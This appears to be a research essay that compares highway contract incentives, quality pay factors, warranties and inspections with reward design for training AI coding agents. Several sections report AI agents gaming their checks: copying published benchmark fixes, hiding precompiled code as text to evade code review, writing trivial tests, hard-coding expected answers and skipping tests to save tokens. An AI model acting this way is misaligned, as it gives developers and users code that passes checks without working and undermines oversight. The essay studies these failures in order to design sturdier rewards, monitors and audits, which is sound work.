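*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied people working with AI tools rather than agents in training. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). That target is closer to a road contract's time incentive than a token penalty is, because the developers knew about the target and could plan around it.

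Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and can't say how much of the rest came from AI. There was little sign that developers had split their work to raise the count, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

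That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if the company had started accepting a lot of broken code, it would have had to undo more of it. But a change is reverted only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to fix it by removing the change. He and colleagues point out that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

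Developers often repair a fault by adding new code. Estimated bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all requests. He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This check could miss a fault that a colleague repaired, or one that took a month to appear.

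Most of the AI-written code had also been in use for less than a year when the study ended, because the share of pull requests written with AI reached about 90% only in the final months. El-Gafy had the same difficulty with Michigan's newer roads, which had hardly begun to wear.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Less review should let through more faults and cause more reversions, so it is reassuring that the reversion rate held steady. But reviewers also learn the code as they read it, and a team that knows its code less well may take longer to trace a fault.

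*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that people in public AI projects on GitHub typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests. The median gap was about 8 percentage points. It disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors probably account for most of it.

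## Paying for speed only when quality has been shown

A speed bonus does less damage when the penalty for poor work is larger than the gain from rushing. Road agencies pay more or less for asphalt depending on test results, and AI developers can withhold the speed reward from rollouts that fail the verifier. Both methods depend on what the tests can detect. Road contracts also often tie less money to quality than to time.

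### How an agency prices asphalt

An agency can't test every ton of asphalt, so it divides the paving into lots and takes a few samples from each. An example from the West Virginia Department of Transportation (2018) splits 2,500 tons into five equal parts. The agency then uses the samples to estimate what percentage of the lot lies between a lower and an upper limit. FHWA's *Percent Within Limits* recommends this percentage as its "quality measure of choice".

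Indiana DOT (2008) gives the usual formulas. With a sample average of $\bar{x}$, a standard deviation of $s$, and lower and upper limits $L$ and $U$, the agency calculates

$$Q_L = \frac{\bar{x} - L}{s}, \qquad Q_U = \frac{U - \bar{x}}{s}$$

A table converts $Q_L$ into the percentage of material above the lower limit and $Q_U$ into the percentage below the upper limit. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives the percentage within limits.

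For example, Oklahoma DOT (2016) allows density to range from 2 points below the target to 3 points above it. The target is typically 94% of the maximum, so the limits are 92 and 97. If five cores measure 92.0, 92.4, 93.1, 93.7 and 93.8, the average is 93.0 and the standard deviation is 0.79. $Q_L$ is then 1.26, which means that about 91% of the material is above the lower limit. The upper limit is five standard deviations above the average, so practically nothing exceeds it. The lot is therefore about 91% within limits, just above the 90% that Oklahoma considers acceptable.

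The agency then works out a pay factor, the share of the full price that the lot earns. One such equation is

$$PF = 0.024\,PWL - 0.0001\,PWL^2 - 0.35$$

where $PWL$ is the percentage within limits. It pays 100% of the price at 90% within limits and 105% at 100%. The lot in the example earns 100.5%.

If the average stayed at 93.0 but the standard deviation doubled, only 72% of the lot would be within limits, and the pay factor would drop to 86%. Tying pay to variation as well as the average is useful because a hurried crew may leave more weak spots without changing the average much. In Kentucky, projects with and without time incentives had almost the same average density, but those with incentives had more samples in the penalty range.

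### Whether the deduction is large enough

Suppose the lot is worth $200,000 and density accounts for half of its combined pay factor. Doubling the standard deviation costs the contractor about $14,500. If careless rolling saves a day and the time bonus is $20,000 a day, the contractor still gains $5,500.

Actual deductions can be much smaller. In one of West Virginia DOT's examples, half of the material at the joints between lanes is too loose, and the contractor loses $2,083. The largest deduction the formula can produce is $12,500.

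Federal advice also allows more money for speed than for quality. Fouch (2023), in *Use of Quality Price Adjustments in Federal-Aid Highway Construction*, notes that FHWA has traditionally endorsed quality bonuses of up to about 5% of the unit price. The recommended cap on time bonuses is 5% of the whole contract. On a $10 million contract with $3 million of asphalt, a contractor could earn up to $500,000 for finishing early but up to about $150,000 for good asphalt.

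An agency could close this gap by paying the time bonus only if every lot reached 90% within limits. But an estimate based on five cores is noisy. If 95% of a lot is actually within limits and the densities follow a normal curve, the estimate will fall below 90% about one time in five. With ten such lots, a careful contractor would lose its bonus about nine times out of ten. Applying the condition to the average of all the lots would be much fairer.

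There is little direct evidence that quality adjustments stop contractors from rushing. Kentucky's contractors mostly earned net quality bonuses on accelerated jobs, but the state had no accelerated jobs without quality adjustments for comparison. Michigan's study matched projects by type of quality adjustment, so it can't show what effect the adjustments had either.

### Separate rewards and success gates

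AI developers can also reward quality separately. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with separate rewards for passing tests, keeping to a length limit and avoiding bugs. They show that adding such rewards together before applying GRPO loses information. If one of two rollouts earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Their method scales each reward before adding them, so earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one. On competition maths problems with a length limit, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more of the answers short.

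Giving correctness a larger weight than brevity may not make a model prioritize it. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn, as a reward for brevity usually is, the model may concentrate on that reward regardless of the weights. They got better results on the objective they cared about most by giving the easy reward only once the harder one had reached a threshold. A success-gated length penalty applies the same rule.

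Without a gate, even a small length penalty can have a large effect on failed rollouts. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) considers two wrong answers of different lengths under GRPO and claims to prove that the shorter one's advantage grows without limit as the lengths get closer. With only two answers, the advantages actually stay at +1 for the shorter and −1 for the longer. That is still a problem, because being one token shorter counts for as much as being right. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, both wrong ones earn zero and their lengths don't affect the update.

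The same gate can cover other penalties. *TreeFlex* (2026) penalises failed actions and, in web research tasks, searches outside the assigned scope, but only in successful rollouts. Avoiding difficult commands therefore can't raise an agent's reward in a rollout that fails. But the agent also learns nothing from these penalties about the mistakes in its failed rollouts, which may be the more serious ones.

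The evidence for gating is stronger in AI training than in road building because developers can remove the gate and rerun the experiment. Xie and colleagues did this with the search agents that almost stopped searching.

### Caps and free allowances

According to FHWA's 1984 account of lifting its ban on early-completion bonuses, the agency had considered them "of doubtful value" and too open to abuse. It later recommended a 5% cap, based on the average bonus in its trials. The cap was meant mainly to protect the budget if a state set too generous a deadline, and had little to do with quality. In one survey, half of the completed projects had paid the maximum.

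A cap may protect quality anyway. With a bonus of $20,000 a day on a $10 million contract, the contractor reaches the cap by finishing 25 days early and has no reason to rush beyond that. If saving the last few days takes the most haste, the cap removes the incentive where it does the most harm. But the cap doesn't help when a job is running late, and FHWA recommends no limit on the late charge.

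A free token allowance works like a bonus cap, since an agent already within the allowance gains nothing by using fewer tokens. The hard part of both is setting the threshold. To avoid paying for slack in the schedule, FHWA recommends basing the deadline on a good contractor working extended shifts with extra workers. A developer who wants an agent to check its work should be more generous. The developer could measure how many tokens successful rollouts use when they include a full set of tests, then set the allowance slightly higher. Some agents would waste tokens within the allowance, but that is probably better than teaching them to skip tests.

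Developers can also cap the deduction, as Ruan and colleagues do for each turn and for the whole rollout. Developers have more reason to do this than a road agency has to cap late charges, because an agent can escape a growing penalty by giving up, whereas a contractor that walked off the job would presumably have to pay for the damage.

Another way to leave room for useful work is to penalise only some turns. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) penalises the turns in which a coding agent was least uncertain about what to write. With this method, the agent solved more tasks with fewer tokens than it did with penalties on a random 20% of turns or on the 20% with the most uncertainty. Penalising a larger share of turns generally saved more tokens but lowered the success rate. The method could still discourage routine checks, because an agent may have little uncertainty about what to write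 when it runs its usual tests.

FHWA also advises states to limit time incentives to projects where delay is especially costly, such as busy urban roads, closed major bridges and jobs with long detours. States should drop the incentive if the savings to drivers don't justify the payment, or if the justified payment is too small to motivate the contractor. A developer could similarly reserve length penalties for tasks where someone is waiting for the result, and leave them out for overnight jobs or changes to sensitive code.

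FHWA advises using incentives sparingly, but in Bajari and Lewis's simulations, a small incentive on many contracts captured most of the benefit. FHWA's advice makes sense partly because each incentive contract needs careful design and quick decisions from the agency's staff. A length penalty takes almost no work to administer, so this reason for restraint is weaker for a developer. The stronger reason is that the verifier may miss important faults, and that risk varies from task to task.

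### Fixed rewards for reaching a target

A milestone reward gives a fixed amount for reaching a target and nothing extra for exceeding it. Florida DOT's *Incentives/Disincentives* allows time incentives for specific milestones within a road project as well as for the whole contract.

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used milestone rewards to train an agent to write GPU kernels. An incorrect kernel got −1 and a correct one got at least 1. The reward rose to 2 if the kernel took over 5% less time than the original PyTorch program, and to 3 if it also took over 5% less time than the version from PyTorch's compiler. For comparison, they trained another version in which the reward for a correct kernel was its raw speedup ratio. The table gives the results on 250 tasks.

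| | Fixed rewards | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Faster than the original program | 98.4% | 90.4% |
| Faster than the compiler's version | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Average speedup over the compiler's version | 2.11 times | 1.25 times |

The fixed rewards produced faster kernels even though they gave nothing extra for speed beyond the 5% margin. Dai and colleagues explain that some programs are far easier to speed up than others. If one kernel can easily be made 20 times as fast and another only 1.2 times as fast, a reward based on the speedup ratio favors the first far more, even if the second required better work. A single false or noisy measurement can also produce a huge reward. The 5% margin helps stop the agent from earning a milestone through small timing errors.

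The difference in correctness is only five tasks, so the comparison is much better evidence about speed than about quality. Dai and colleagues also used a training method that doesn't rescale rewards within each task. Milestones might help less with GRPO, because its rescaling would reduce the advantage of tasks with large speedups.

Milestones share a weakness with road quality payments set by a table with steps, where a tiny change in a test result can be worth a lot of money. Fouch encourages states to calculate the pay factor from an equation instead, because the equation is "less susceptible to fraud". With milestones, a kernel that saves 4.9% of the compiler's time earns a reward of 2 and one that saves 5.1% earns 3, so a kernel just below the threshold could cross it by using slightly less accurate arithmetic.

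A smooth score with an upper limit avoids both the steps and the huge rewards. Lin and colleagues score a correct kernel by

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{(T_k - T_{\min}) + (T_b - T_{\min})}$$

where $T_k$ is the kernel's time, $T_b$ is the time of an already optimised baseline and $T_{\min}$ is the shortest time they calculate the hardware would allow. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a minimum of 50, a kernel gets 0.5 at 100 microseconds, 0.83 at 60 and 1 at 50. If a kernel appears to beat the minimum, they investigate it for cheating and check whether the minimum itself was wrong.

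They designed this score to compare kernels, and it has a drawback as a training reward. Cutting the runtime from 100 microseconds to 90 adds 0.06 to the score, while cutting it from 60 to 50 adds 0.17. The score therefore rewards the last improvements most, when an agent may have few honest ways left to make the kernel faster. A curve that flattened near the minimum runtime would be safer.

### Protecting the tests and the timer

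A quality gate does little good if the party seeking the bonus controls the test. According to South Carolina DOT, the contractor generally does the quality control and acceptance testing for asphalt. The state tests some of the plant samples to verify the contractor's results, and it tests the cores taken from the road. Federal rules require independent checks of this kind when a contractor's own tests count towards acceptance. Fouch describes these checks as a continuing challenge and as particularly important when the contract includes a bonus.

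Developers can further restrict an agent's access to its tests. Dai and colleagues use file permissions to stop the agent from changing the test and timing scripts. Kim and colleagues hide the new tests and the reference solution from their coding agent.

Even when the tests are hidden, an agent can pass them by finding and copying the published fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes changes made to a benchmark after agents exploited it. The repaired version hides the project's original history, gives the agent a new one with a single entry, and blocks network access to GitHub.

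When speed is rewarded, the timer has to include all the work. Lin and colleagues make the timer wait for hidden work to finish and monitor how many threads the program uses. They also have a language model read the code for tricks that these checks would miss. Some agents got around source-code review by storing precompiled machine code as a long string of text and loading it when the program ran.

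Stricter rules can also exclude honest work. Lin and colleagues, for example, ban extra streams, which legitimate programs may use to run faster. Their way of handling memory can also put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that use more than half of the chip's memory. They accept these drawbacks for their benchmark, but a developer who trained an agent under the same rules might teach it to avoid useful techniques.

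### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A test that is protected from tampering can still miss problems. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

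Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The agents couldn't respond to comments, unlike human contributors, who usually can, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The exact share is therefore out of date, but the study is good evidence that code can pass tests without being ready to use.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tries to build the maintainer's judgement into the grading. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They list the requirements a change must meet to be accepted, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. The checks include ordinary tests, limits on which files the agent may change, and a language model's review of the code. Tests the agent writes may also have to fail on the old code, which helps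 to show that they detect the original problem.

In one task, the agent had to send all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of long messages and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was correct, but a later change to the new function could have split the messages between two places. This counts as a blocking fault in the task, although an ordinary test of the output would not catch it.

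Each task's author also tries to write a bad solution that the grader passes and a good one that it rejects. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere they give the same figure for grading errors of both kinds.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds 43% more blocking requirements and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

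Training with a gate this strict would take a lot of human labor. The first version's 150 tasks took maintainers more than 6,000 hours, and Kim and colleagues used about 1,500 tasks to train even a small agent. An agent that rarely passed would also have few successes to learn from. Developers could instead use such tasks to compare models trained with and without a length penalty, which would show whether the penalty had made the code harder to maintain.

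### What a gate leaves out

Even a verifier that the agent can't edit may check only a small part of the request. Kim and colleagues extracted the requirements from their task descriptions and looked for a test that matched each one. In the best of five training rounds, they found a match for only 37.6% of the requirements. The real gap is probably smaller, because one test can cover several requirements indirectly and the projects' existing tests may cover others. But a success gate gives the agent no reason to spend tokens on a requirement that no test covers.

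Speed tests have similar gaps. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster program for comparing networks. The correctness tests cover many kinds of network, but the speed test uses only random networks of 300 points with five connections each. The program has to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the original on these random networks, and the agent's instructions include this requirement. A program that is fast on such networks and slow on all others could pass both tests.

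Adding more checks helps, but an agent or contractor can learn to satisfy those too. For example, an agent could write a test that only checks that its new function exists. The test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, even if the function gave wrong answers.

Arizona's road checklists have a comparable loophole. The National Academies' *Incentive/Disincentive Program for Superior Quality* describes a highway interchange project on which the state paid a bonus for work that passed its first inspection. The checklists covered things that are hard to see later, such as the curing of concrete and the depth of the steel inside it. Replaced work scored zero on its original checklist, so the contractor had good reason to find mistakes before the inspector did.

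Inspectors and the contractor's staff marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and items that nobody could inspect also went into the last group. The score was

$$\text{percent conforming} = \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}} \times 100$$

Suppose a drainage checklist has 37 items marked "yes" and three marked "no". The score is 92.5%, below the 95% required for that kind of work. If the crew had covered two of the three faulty items before the inspection, the score would be 37 out of 38, or 97.4%, and the contractor would earn the point. Counting an item as "no" whenever the crew covered it before the inspection would remove the incentive to hide faulty work.

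Experienced reviewers also miss faults. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's checks often found subtle errors in the original versions. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the project's own code. A quality check based on the original maintainers' approval would have missed the hole, and a user would have needed protection after delivery, such as a warranty.

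## Checks and liability after the work is delivered

A road agency can deal with some of the faults that acceptance tests miss by keeping the contractor responsible for the road after it opens. A developer can keep checking an agent's work after it passes the verifier, but can't charge the agent for repairs.

### What a road warranty covers

Under a warranty, the contractor repairs certain faults at its own expense for a set number of years. The National Academies' *Performance-Based Pavement Warranty Practices* (2020) describes how several agencies write these warranties. Florida's asphalt warranty lasts three years and sets a limit for each kind of damage. If ruts on a fast road get deeper than a quarter of an inch, for example, the contractor has to replace every layer across the full lane, unless the state approves another repair.

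In Florida, the contractor doesn't have to pay for a failure if the state designed the pavement too thin, if heavy traffic exceeds the design load by 25% or more, or if the fault began in older layers beneath the new work. These exclusions seem fair, but they require somebody to establish why a road failed. A three-person board settles disputes.

Warranties are also short compared with the life of a road. Wisconsin expects new asphalt to last 15 to 20 years and usually asks for a five-year warranty. Suppose a contractor earns an extra $20,000 time bonus by rushing the rolling, which creates a 30% chance of a $100,000 repair. The expected repair cost is $30,000. If half of these repairs are needed after the warranty ends, the contractor expects to pay only $15,000, so rushing is still profitable.

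Wisconsin's transportation department says that cracks and potholes generally appear within several years of poor construction. If so, a five-year warranty on asphalt covers more of the risk than its length suggests. A warranty of that length would do little about a bridge deck whose steel takes ten years to rust.

### Whether warranted roads last longer

Some of the best evidence comes from the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Construction and Inspection of Asphalt State Highways* (2011), which compares 33 warranted projects from 2002 to 2004 with ordinary ones from the same years. The table gives the share of miles that scored better than the state average for their age.

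| Age in years | Surface damage: warranted | Surface damage: ordinary | Smoothness: warranted | Smoothness: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 81.0% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 54.6% | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 50.9% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| 6 | 44.8% | 54.8% | 67.7% | 67.5% |

The warranted roads did at least as well as ordinary roads for five years. In the sixth, when nearly all the warranties had run out, they had more damage and were no smoother. A contractor that built its roads to last exactly as long as the warranty would produce this pattern, but it would be hard to time a road's wear that precisely. The sixth-year figures probably also cover fewer roads, because those from 2004 had only just reached that age. Wisconsin prefers to use warranties on quiet rural highways, which could explain some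 of the early advantage.

Battaglia (2009), in *Pavement Warranty Program in Wisconsin*, followed roads for longer. For asphalt on a flexible base, the median damage score after 12 years was 18 with a warranty and 43 without (lower is better). For asphalt over old concrete, she found no difference during the first ten years. The large 12-year difference is based on few roads, because Wisconsin had only three warranted asphalt projects in 1995, totaling 17 miles, and no later project was old enough to count.

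Battaglia also found that warranted asphalt cost about 17% less per ton. The auditors point out that this figure leaves out repairs the state pays for when it excuses the contractor. During construction of a $4.2 million stretch of Interstate 94, the state agreed that the contractor wouldn't be responsible for cracks caused by the base. Such cracks appeared, and in 2010 the state paid the same contractor $4.3 million to repair them.

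Results from other states conflict. The Colorado Department of Transportation compared ten warranted projects with similar ordinary ones over ten years. The warranted roads were rougher, had slightly deeper ruts and cost $12,635 more per lane-mile to build. In Indiana, five warranted roads cost 12 to 30% less per ton for each year of service than their comparison roads. Roads & Bridges' *Running back guarantee?* notes that the choice of comparison roads could have biased this result, since one of them might have failed early because of unexpected traffic.

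According to the Ohio Department of Transportation's *2006 Status of the Warranty Program* (2007), the state's districts thought that contractors had become more conscientious under warranties but weren't producing significantly better work. Warranted asphalt cost about 1% more than ordinary asphalt, and warranted concrete pavement cost 7.8% less than ordinary concrete pavement. A 1999 state law had required warranties on at least a fifth of construction projects. According to FHWA, the legislature had turned that minimum into a maximum by 2005, and Ohio dropped warranties in 2009.

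Of the 50 American and Canadian agencies that answered the National Academies survey, 14 had used warranties and given them up. None could give details of how warranties had affected their roads' performance. The state comparisons also don't separate projects with time incentives from the rest, so there is no direct evidence that a warranty stops a contractor from rushing.

### Late inspections and missing records

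A warranty is only useful if the agency finds the fault in time and can show that the contractor caused it. Of the 34 warranted projects that Wisconsin's auditors reviewed, 12 missed at least one standard during the warranty. The state told contractors to repair six of these at their own expense. On another five, its regional offices decided that the contractor wasn't responsible for at least some of the damage, but they had no written evidence for two of those decisions. The offices also couldn't document that contractors had done the required repairs on six projects, although the auditors found no sign that any work was missing.

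The contractor on the remaining project at first refused to do the repairs because the state had asked for them four months after the warranty expired, but it later agreed. On 18 of 33 projects, including all 13 whose warranties expired in 2009, the state unit that inspects pavements delivered its final results after the warranty had expired. The unit blamed a software problem and an instruction to analyse other roads first.

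The original standards were also lenient. A contractor had to make repairs only if its road was in worse condition than at least 90% of the state's other pavements. Engineers in all five regions told the auditors that this threshold was too weak, and the state tightened the standards in December 2010.

A more basic problem is that Wisconsin used warranties in place of inspection, which can weaken the warranties themselves. Contractors didn't have to test the materials in a warranted road, and the state's engineers didn't test them either. In 2009, a contractor paved part of Interstate 94 in bad weather. The Federal Highway Administration said that without the warranty, tests would have revealed the quality problems and the contractor would have corrected them during construction. It also warned that poor records of the paving could make it harder to find out why a warranted road had failed.

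Ohio had a different problem with its warranties. They didn't reduce the need for inspection, because both sides documented the work heavily in case of a dispute, a practice the Ohio Department of Transportation calls "case building". Yet inspectors had less power than on an ordinary job, since they could point out an obvious defect to the contractor but usually couldn't stop the work.

Michigan has one of the largest warranty programmes, with more than 4,200 projects covered by 2019. Equipment World's *Michigan DOT doesn't hold contractors to project warranties, audit finds* (2015) reports that slightly more than half of the expired warranties needed corrective action. The state's transportation director told Pluta (2015) that one challenge was to avoid spending more on enforcement than the state saved.

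Enforcement has improved since then. By the time of the National Academies study, Michigan had called contractors back to about 7.6% of its warranted projects, and only eight cases had gone to a dispute panel. In six of those, the state and the contractor shared the cost. The 7.6% would not include projects that needed repairs the state never requested.

It remains unclear whether the warranty programme is worth its cost. State auditors recommended an evaluation, but Michigan Department of Transportation's *Use of Warranties Follow-up Audit* (2023) rejects that recommendation, citing limited resources, inconclusive earlier reviews and the legislature's insistence on keeping warranties. The department stopped requiring warranties only on small single-layer resurfacing jobs, which had the fewest callbacks.

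### Bonds, withheld payment and ratings

A warranty is worth little if the contractor has gone out of business. Agencies therefore ask for a bond, a guarantee from another company (the surety) that it will pay if the contractor doesn't. In Michigan, if a contractor ignores repeated notices, the state makes a claim on the bond and the surety has the repairs done.

For a new asphalt road, Michigan's bond is $1 million or 5% of the contract, whichever is less. On a $10 million contract that is $500,000, the same as the largest time bonus FHWA recommends. The bond would pay for many surface repairs but probably not for rebuilding the road. It doesn't help anyone find the fault, and it ends with the warranty.

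Bonds for short warranties are cheap, costing between 0.5% and 1% of the warranted work in Ohio. Wisconsin, however, believes that a bond for more than seven years would cost too much. Sureties also limit how much work they will guarantee for one firm, so a long bond can stop a contractor from bidding on other jobs. The National Academies survey lists this among the main reasons that agencies avoid warranties.

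Withholding payment is simpler, because the agency already has the money. On the Bay Bridge, the oversight committee withheld $8 million after the anchor rods broke. But an agency can withhold only what it still owes, so ordinary withholding doesn't help with a fault that appears after the final payment.

Alberta avoids this problem by spreading the payments over decades. For a section of Edmonton's ring road, described in the National Academies study, the contractor designed, financed and built the road, then had to operate it for 30 years in return for monthly payments. The contract had severe penalties for opening late, which gave the contractor a strong reason to hurry. But a contractor that rushed the paving would have to repair it and, under Alberta's standard terms, pay a fee for each lane it closed, except at night. A road designed for long life must also not need strengthening for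 ten years after the 30-year term ends.

This seems to suit a time bonus better than a five-year warranty does, because the contractor pays for most of the damage that rushing could cause. But it is practical only for large projects with a firm that can finance them, and Alberta had completed construction on just five.

A rating of past performance can affect a firm's future income if the agency uses it. Federal rules allow states to consider past performance when they choose engineering consultants. An A+B score leaves it out, so a poor record doesn't hurt a builder's score.

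Agencies also have to complete the ratings. In 2023, Michigan's auditors found that the state had not rated 375 of 2,259 consultants and that about half of its completed ratings were late, some by almost four years. The follow-up, Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Contractor and Consultant Performance Evaluation Process* (2026), found ratings for all but one of 1,408 contracts, 90% of them within 90 days of completion. These ratings cover engineering consultants, not builders. Michigan now wants each rating within 60 days, which is useful for the next selection but too early to show whether a design will last. A second rating when the road's warranty expires would help show that.

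### Checking the contractor's own tests

All of these remedies depend on inspectors, and 70% of the agencies in Fick and colleagues' survey said that time incentives affected their staffing during construction. Two other researchers, cited in the National Academies appendix on that survey, recommend giving a manager only one A+B project at a time and avoiding back-to-back assignments. Wisconsin's own construction engineering staff shrank by 15% in the five years to 2010, while the state's spending on private engineers for this work grew by 42%.

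On roads without a warranty, Wisconsin has contractors test their own work and then checks some of the results. The contractor measures the density of each asphalt layer at one random spot in every 1,500 feet of lane. An engineer working for the state takes separate measurements at one random spot in every 15,000 feet, and tests more if the two sets of results differ considerably. If the contractor doesn't know where the engineer will test, it can't take extra care there. With so few tests, the engineer is more likely to catch a contractor whose numbers are consistently wrong than to find a single loose patch.

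The engineers also have to carry out the tests. On 41 large projects in 2009, they completed 181 of the 193 required, or 94%. All 12 missing tests were on four projects, which got barely half of the tests they needed. On 14 projects, the engineers didn't test every asphalt mix.

Wisconsin also checks contractors' smoothness measurements. The state's Legislative Audit Bureau compared them with the state's own measurements on three projects, and each time the state's measurements showed a smoother road than the contractor had reported. Three projects are too few to rule out cheating elsewhere, but these contractors showed no sign of inflating their results to earn a bonus.

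### Rewards that depend on later use

The closest thing to a warranty in AI training is a reward that depends on whether the work holds up in use. Cursor trains Composer partly this way, by rewarding edits that users keep. Jackson and colleagues say that users currently respond within an hour of an edit, so the reward is more like an acceptance inspection than a five-year warranty. They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

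Waiting long enough for hidden faults to appear would be much harder. Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours, so if a fault took three months to appear, the version that wrote the code could be more than 400 releases old by then. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version on its own recent work. They say that using older versions' work would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

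Late feedback is also hard to trace to one decision. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to change a program and skips an important test at step 140. Months later the program fails, and the developer gives the whole rollout a reward of −1. In the usual form of GRPO, all 200 steps get the same advantage, so the update discourages the 199 reasonable steps as much as the bad one. With enough rollouts, these undeserved penalties should average out, but faults that take months to appear may be too rare for that. Road agencies have a similar problem. On one Wisconsin highway, the regional office blamed damage on a flawed design, so the contractor didn't have to repair it.

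Whether an edit stays in a program is an imperfect measure of its quality. It may stay because nobody has read it, and users may remove a good edit when they change their minds about the feature.

A developer can make better use of a fault found late by turning it into a new training task. The developer restores the code to the point before the faulty change, writes a test that detects the fault, and has the current model attempt the same job. The feedback then arrives in minutes and applies to the model now in training. This works only for faults somebody has found, but it can make the agent less likely to make similar mistakes elsewhere.

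### Held-out checks and random audits

Hidden tests can find some faults before anyone uses the code. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept 12 hidden test cases for each programming problem. In one training setup, about 31% of the model's attempts passed the visible tests without a shortcut, but only 19% also passed the hidden tests. The visible tests had therefore missed a fault in roughly two in five of the honest solutions.

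If the developer adds hidden tests to the reward, training will favour whatever passes them, even though the agent never sees them. The developer should therefore keep some tests out of training and use them only to measure what the reward still misses.

Some checks take too much compute to do on every rollout, such as running thousands of extra tests, having a stronger model read the code, or searching the log to see whether the agent tested its work. A developer could do these checks on a random sample of the rollouts that pass the verifier, and lower the reward of any that do badly on them.

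How many it has to audit depends on what the agent gains by skipping a check. Suppose skipping one raises the reward by 0.04, because of the tokens saved, and detection lowers it by 1. If the developer audits a share $a$ of the rollouts and an audit finds the missing check with probability $d$, running the check gives the higher average reward when

$$a \times d \times 1 > 0.04$$

If audits always find the missing check, the developer has to audit more than 4% of the rollouts. If they find it only half the time, it has to audit more than 8%. Auditing 8% of the rollouts would add about 40% to token use if each audit used five times as many tokens as the original rollout.

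As on a road job, the developer should penalise a skipped check even when the result has no fault. If one skipped check in 20 leads to a fault and the developer penalises only faults, it would have to audit more than 80% of the rollouts to deter skipping, even if the audits found every fault. If they found only half the faults, auditing every rollout would not be enough. Raising the penalty to 10 would lower the required audit rate to 8% if audits found every fault and 16% if they found half.

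These figures hold only if the developer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Cursor does. If the division is kept, then in groups of four passing rollouts where two run the check and two skip it, the update on average reinforces skipping until audits catch about 37% of the skipped checks. A larger penalty hardly helps, because the division shrinks it.

### Penalties for detected shortcuts

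An automatic monitor can use little enough compute to run on every rollout, which avoids the problem of rare audits. Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with instructions that allowed it to cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. They subtracted a penalty from the reward based on a monitor's estimate of how likely the rollout was to contain a shortcut.

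Without the penalty, 82 to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests came from cheating. With a strong penalty, that share fell to 1 to 5%. Honest passes also rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model wasn't just avoiding the penalty by solving nothing.

Raising the maximum penalty from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 81% to 30%. A pass earned 1, so under the lower maximum, a shortcut that the monitor was sure about still earned 0.5, while an honest failure earned nothing. California had a similar problem with its one-day bids when the charge for finishing late was lower than the gain from promising too few days.

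The result is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary training, because the instructions invited cheating. With neutral instructions, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The experiment also didn't reward speed, and the monitor checked the finished code for shortcuts. It would presumably miss an agent that writes code without such shortcuts but skips a useful test, so a developer would still need to audit the log to catch this.

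### Who pays when an agent's work fails

Bonds and lawsuits make contractors more careful because a firm can foresee the loss. A model owns nothing, so nobody can sue it or sell it a bond. Once its training has ended, a failure doesn't change its behavior on the next job. The user or the company that supplied the model bears the loss. A contract that made the supplier pay for repairs could give it a reason to audit more, but the model's behavior would change only if the supplier used the audit results in further training.

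The developer's main advantage over a highway agency is that it can inspect and repeat the work cheaply. Wisconsin's routine warranty inspections cover two 0.1-mile segments in each mile, and the state's inspectors describe anything more extensive as costly and slow. A developer can keep full logs of every rollout and search them all for a missing test.

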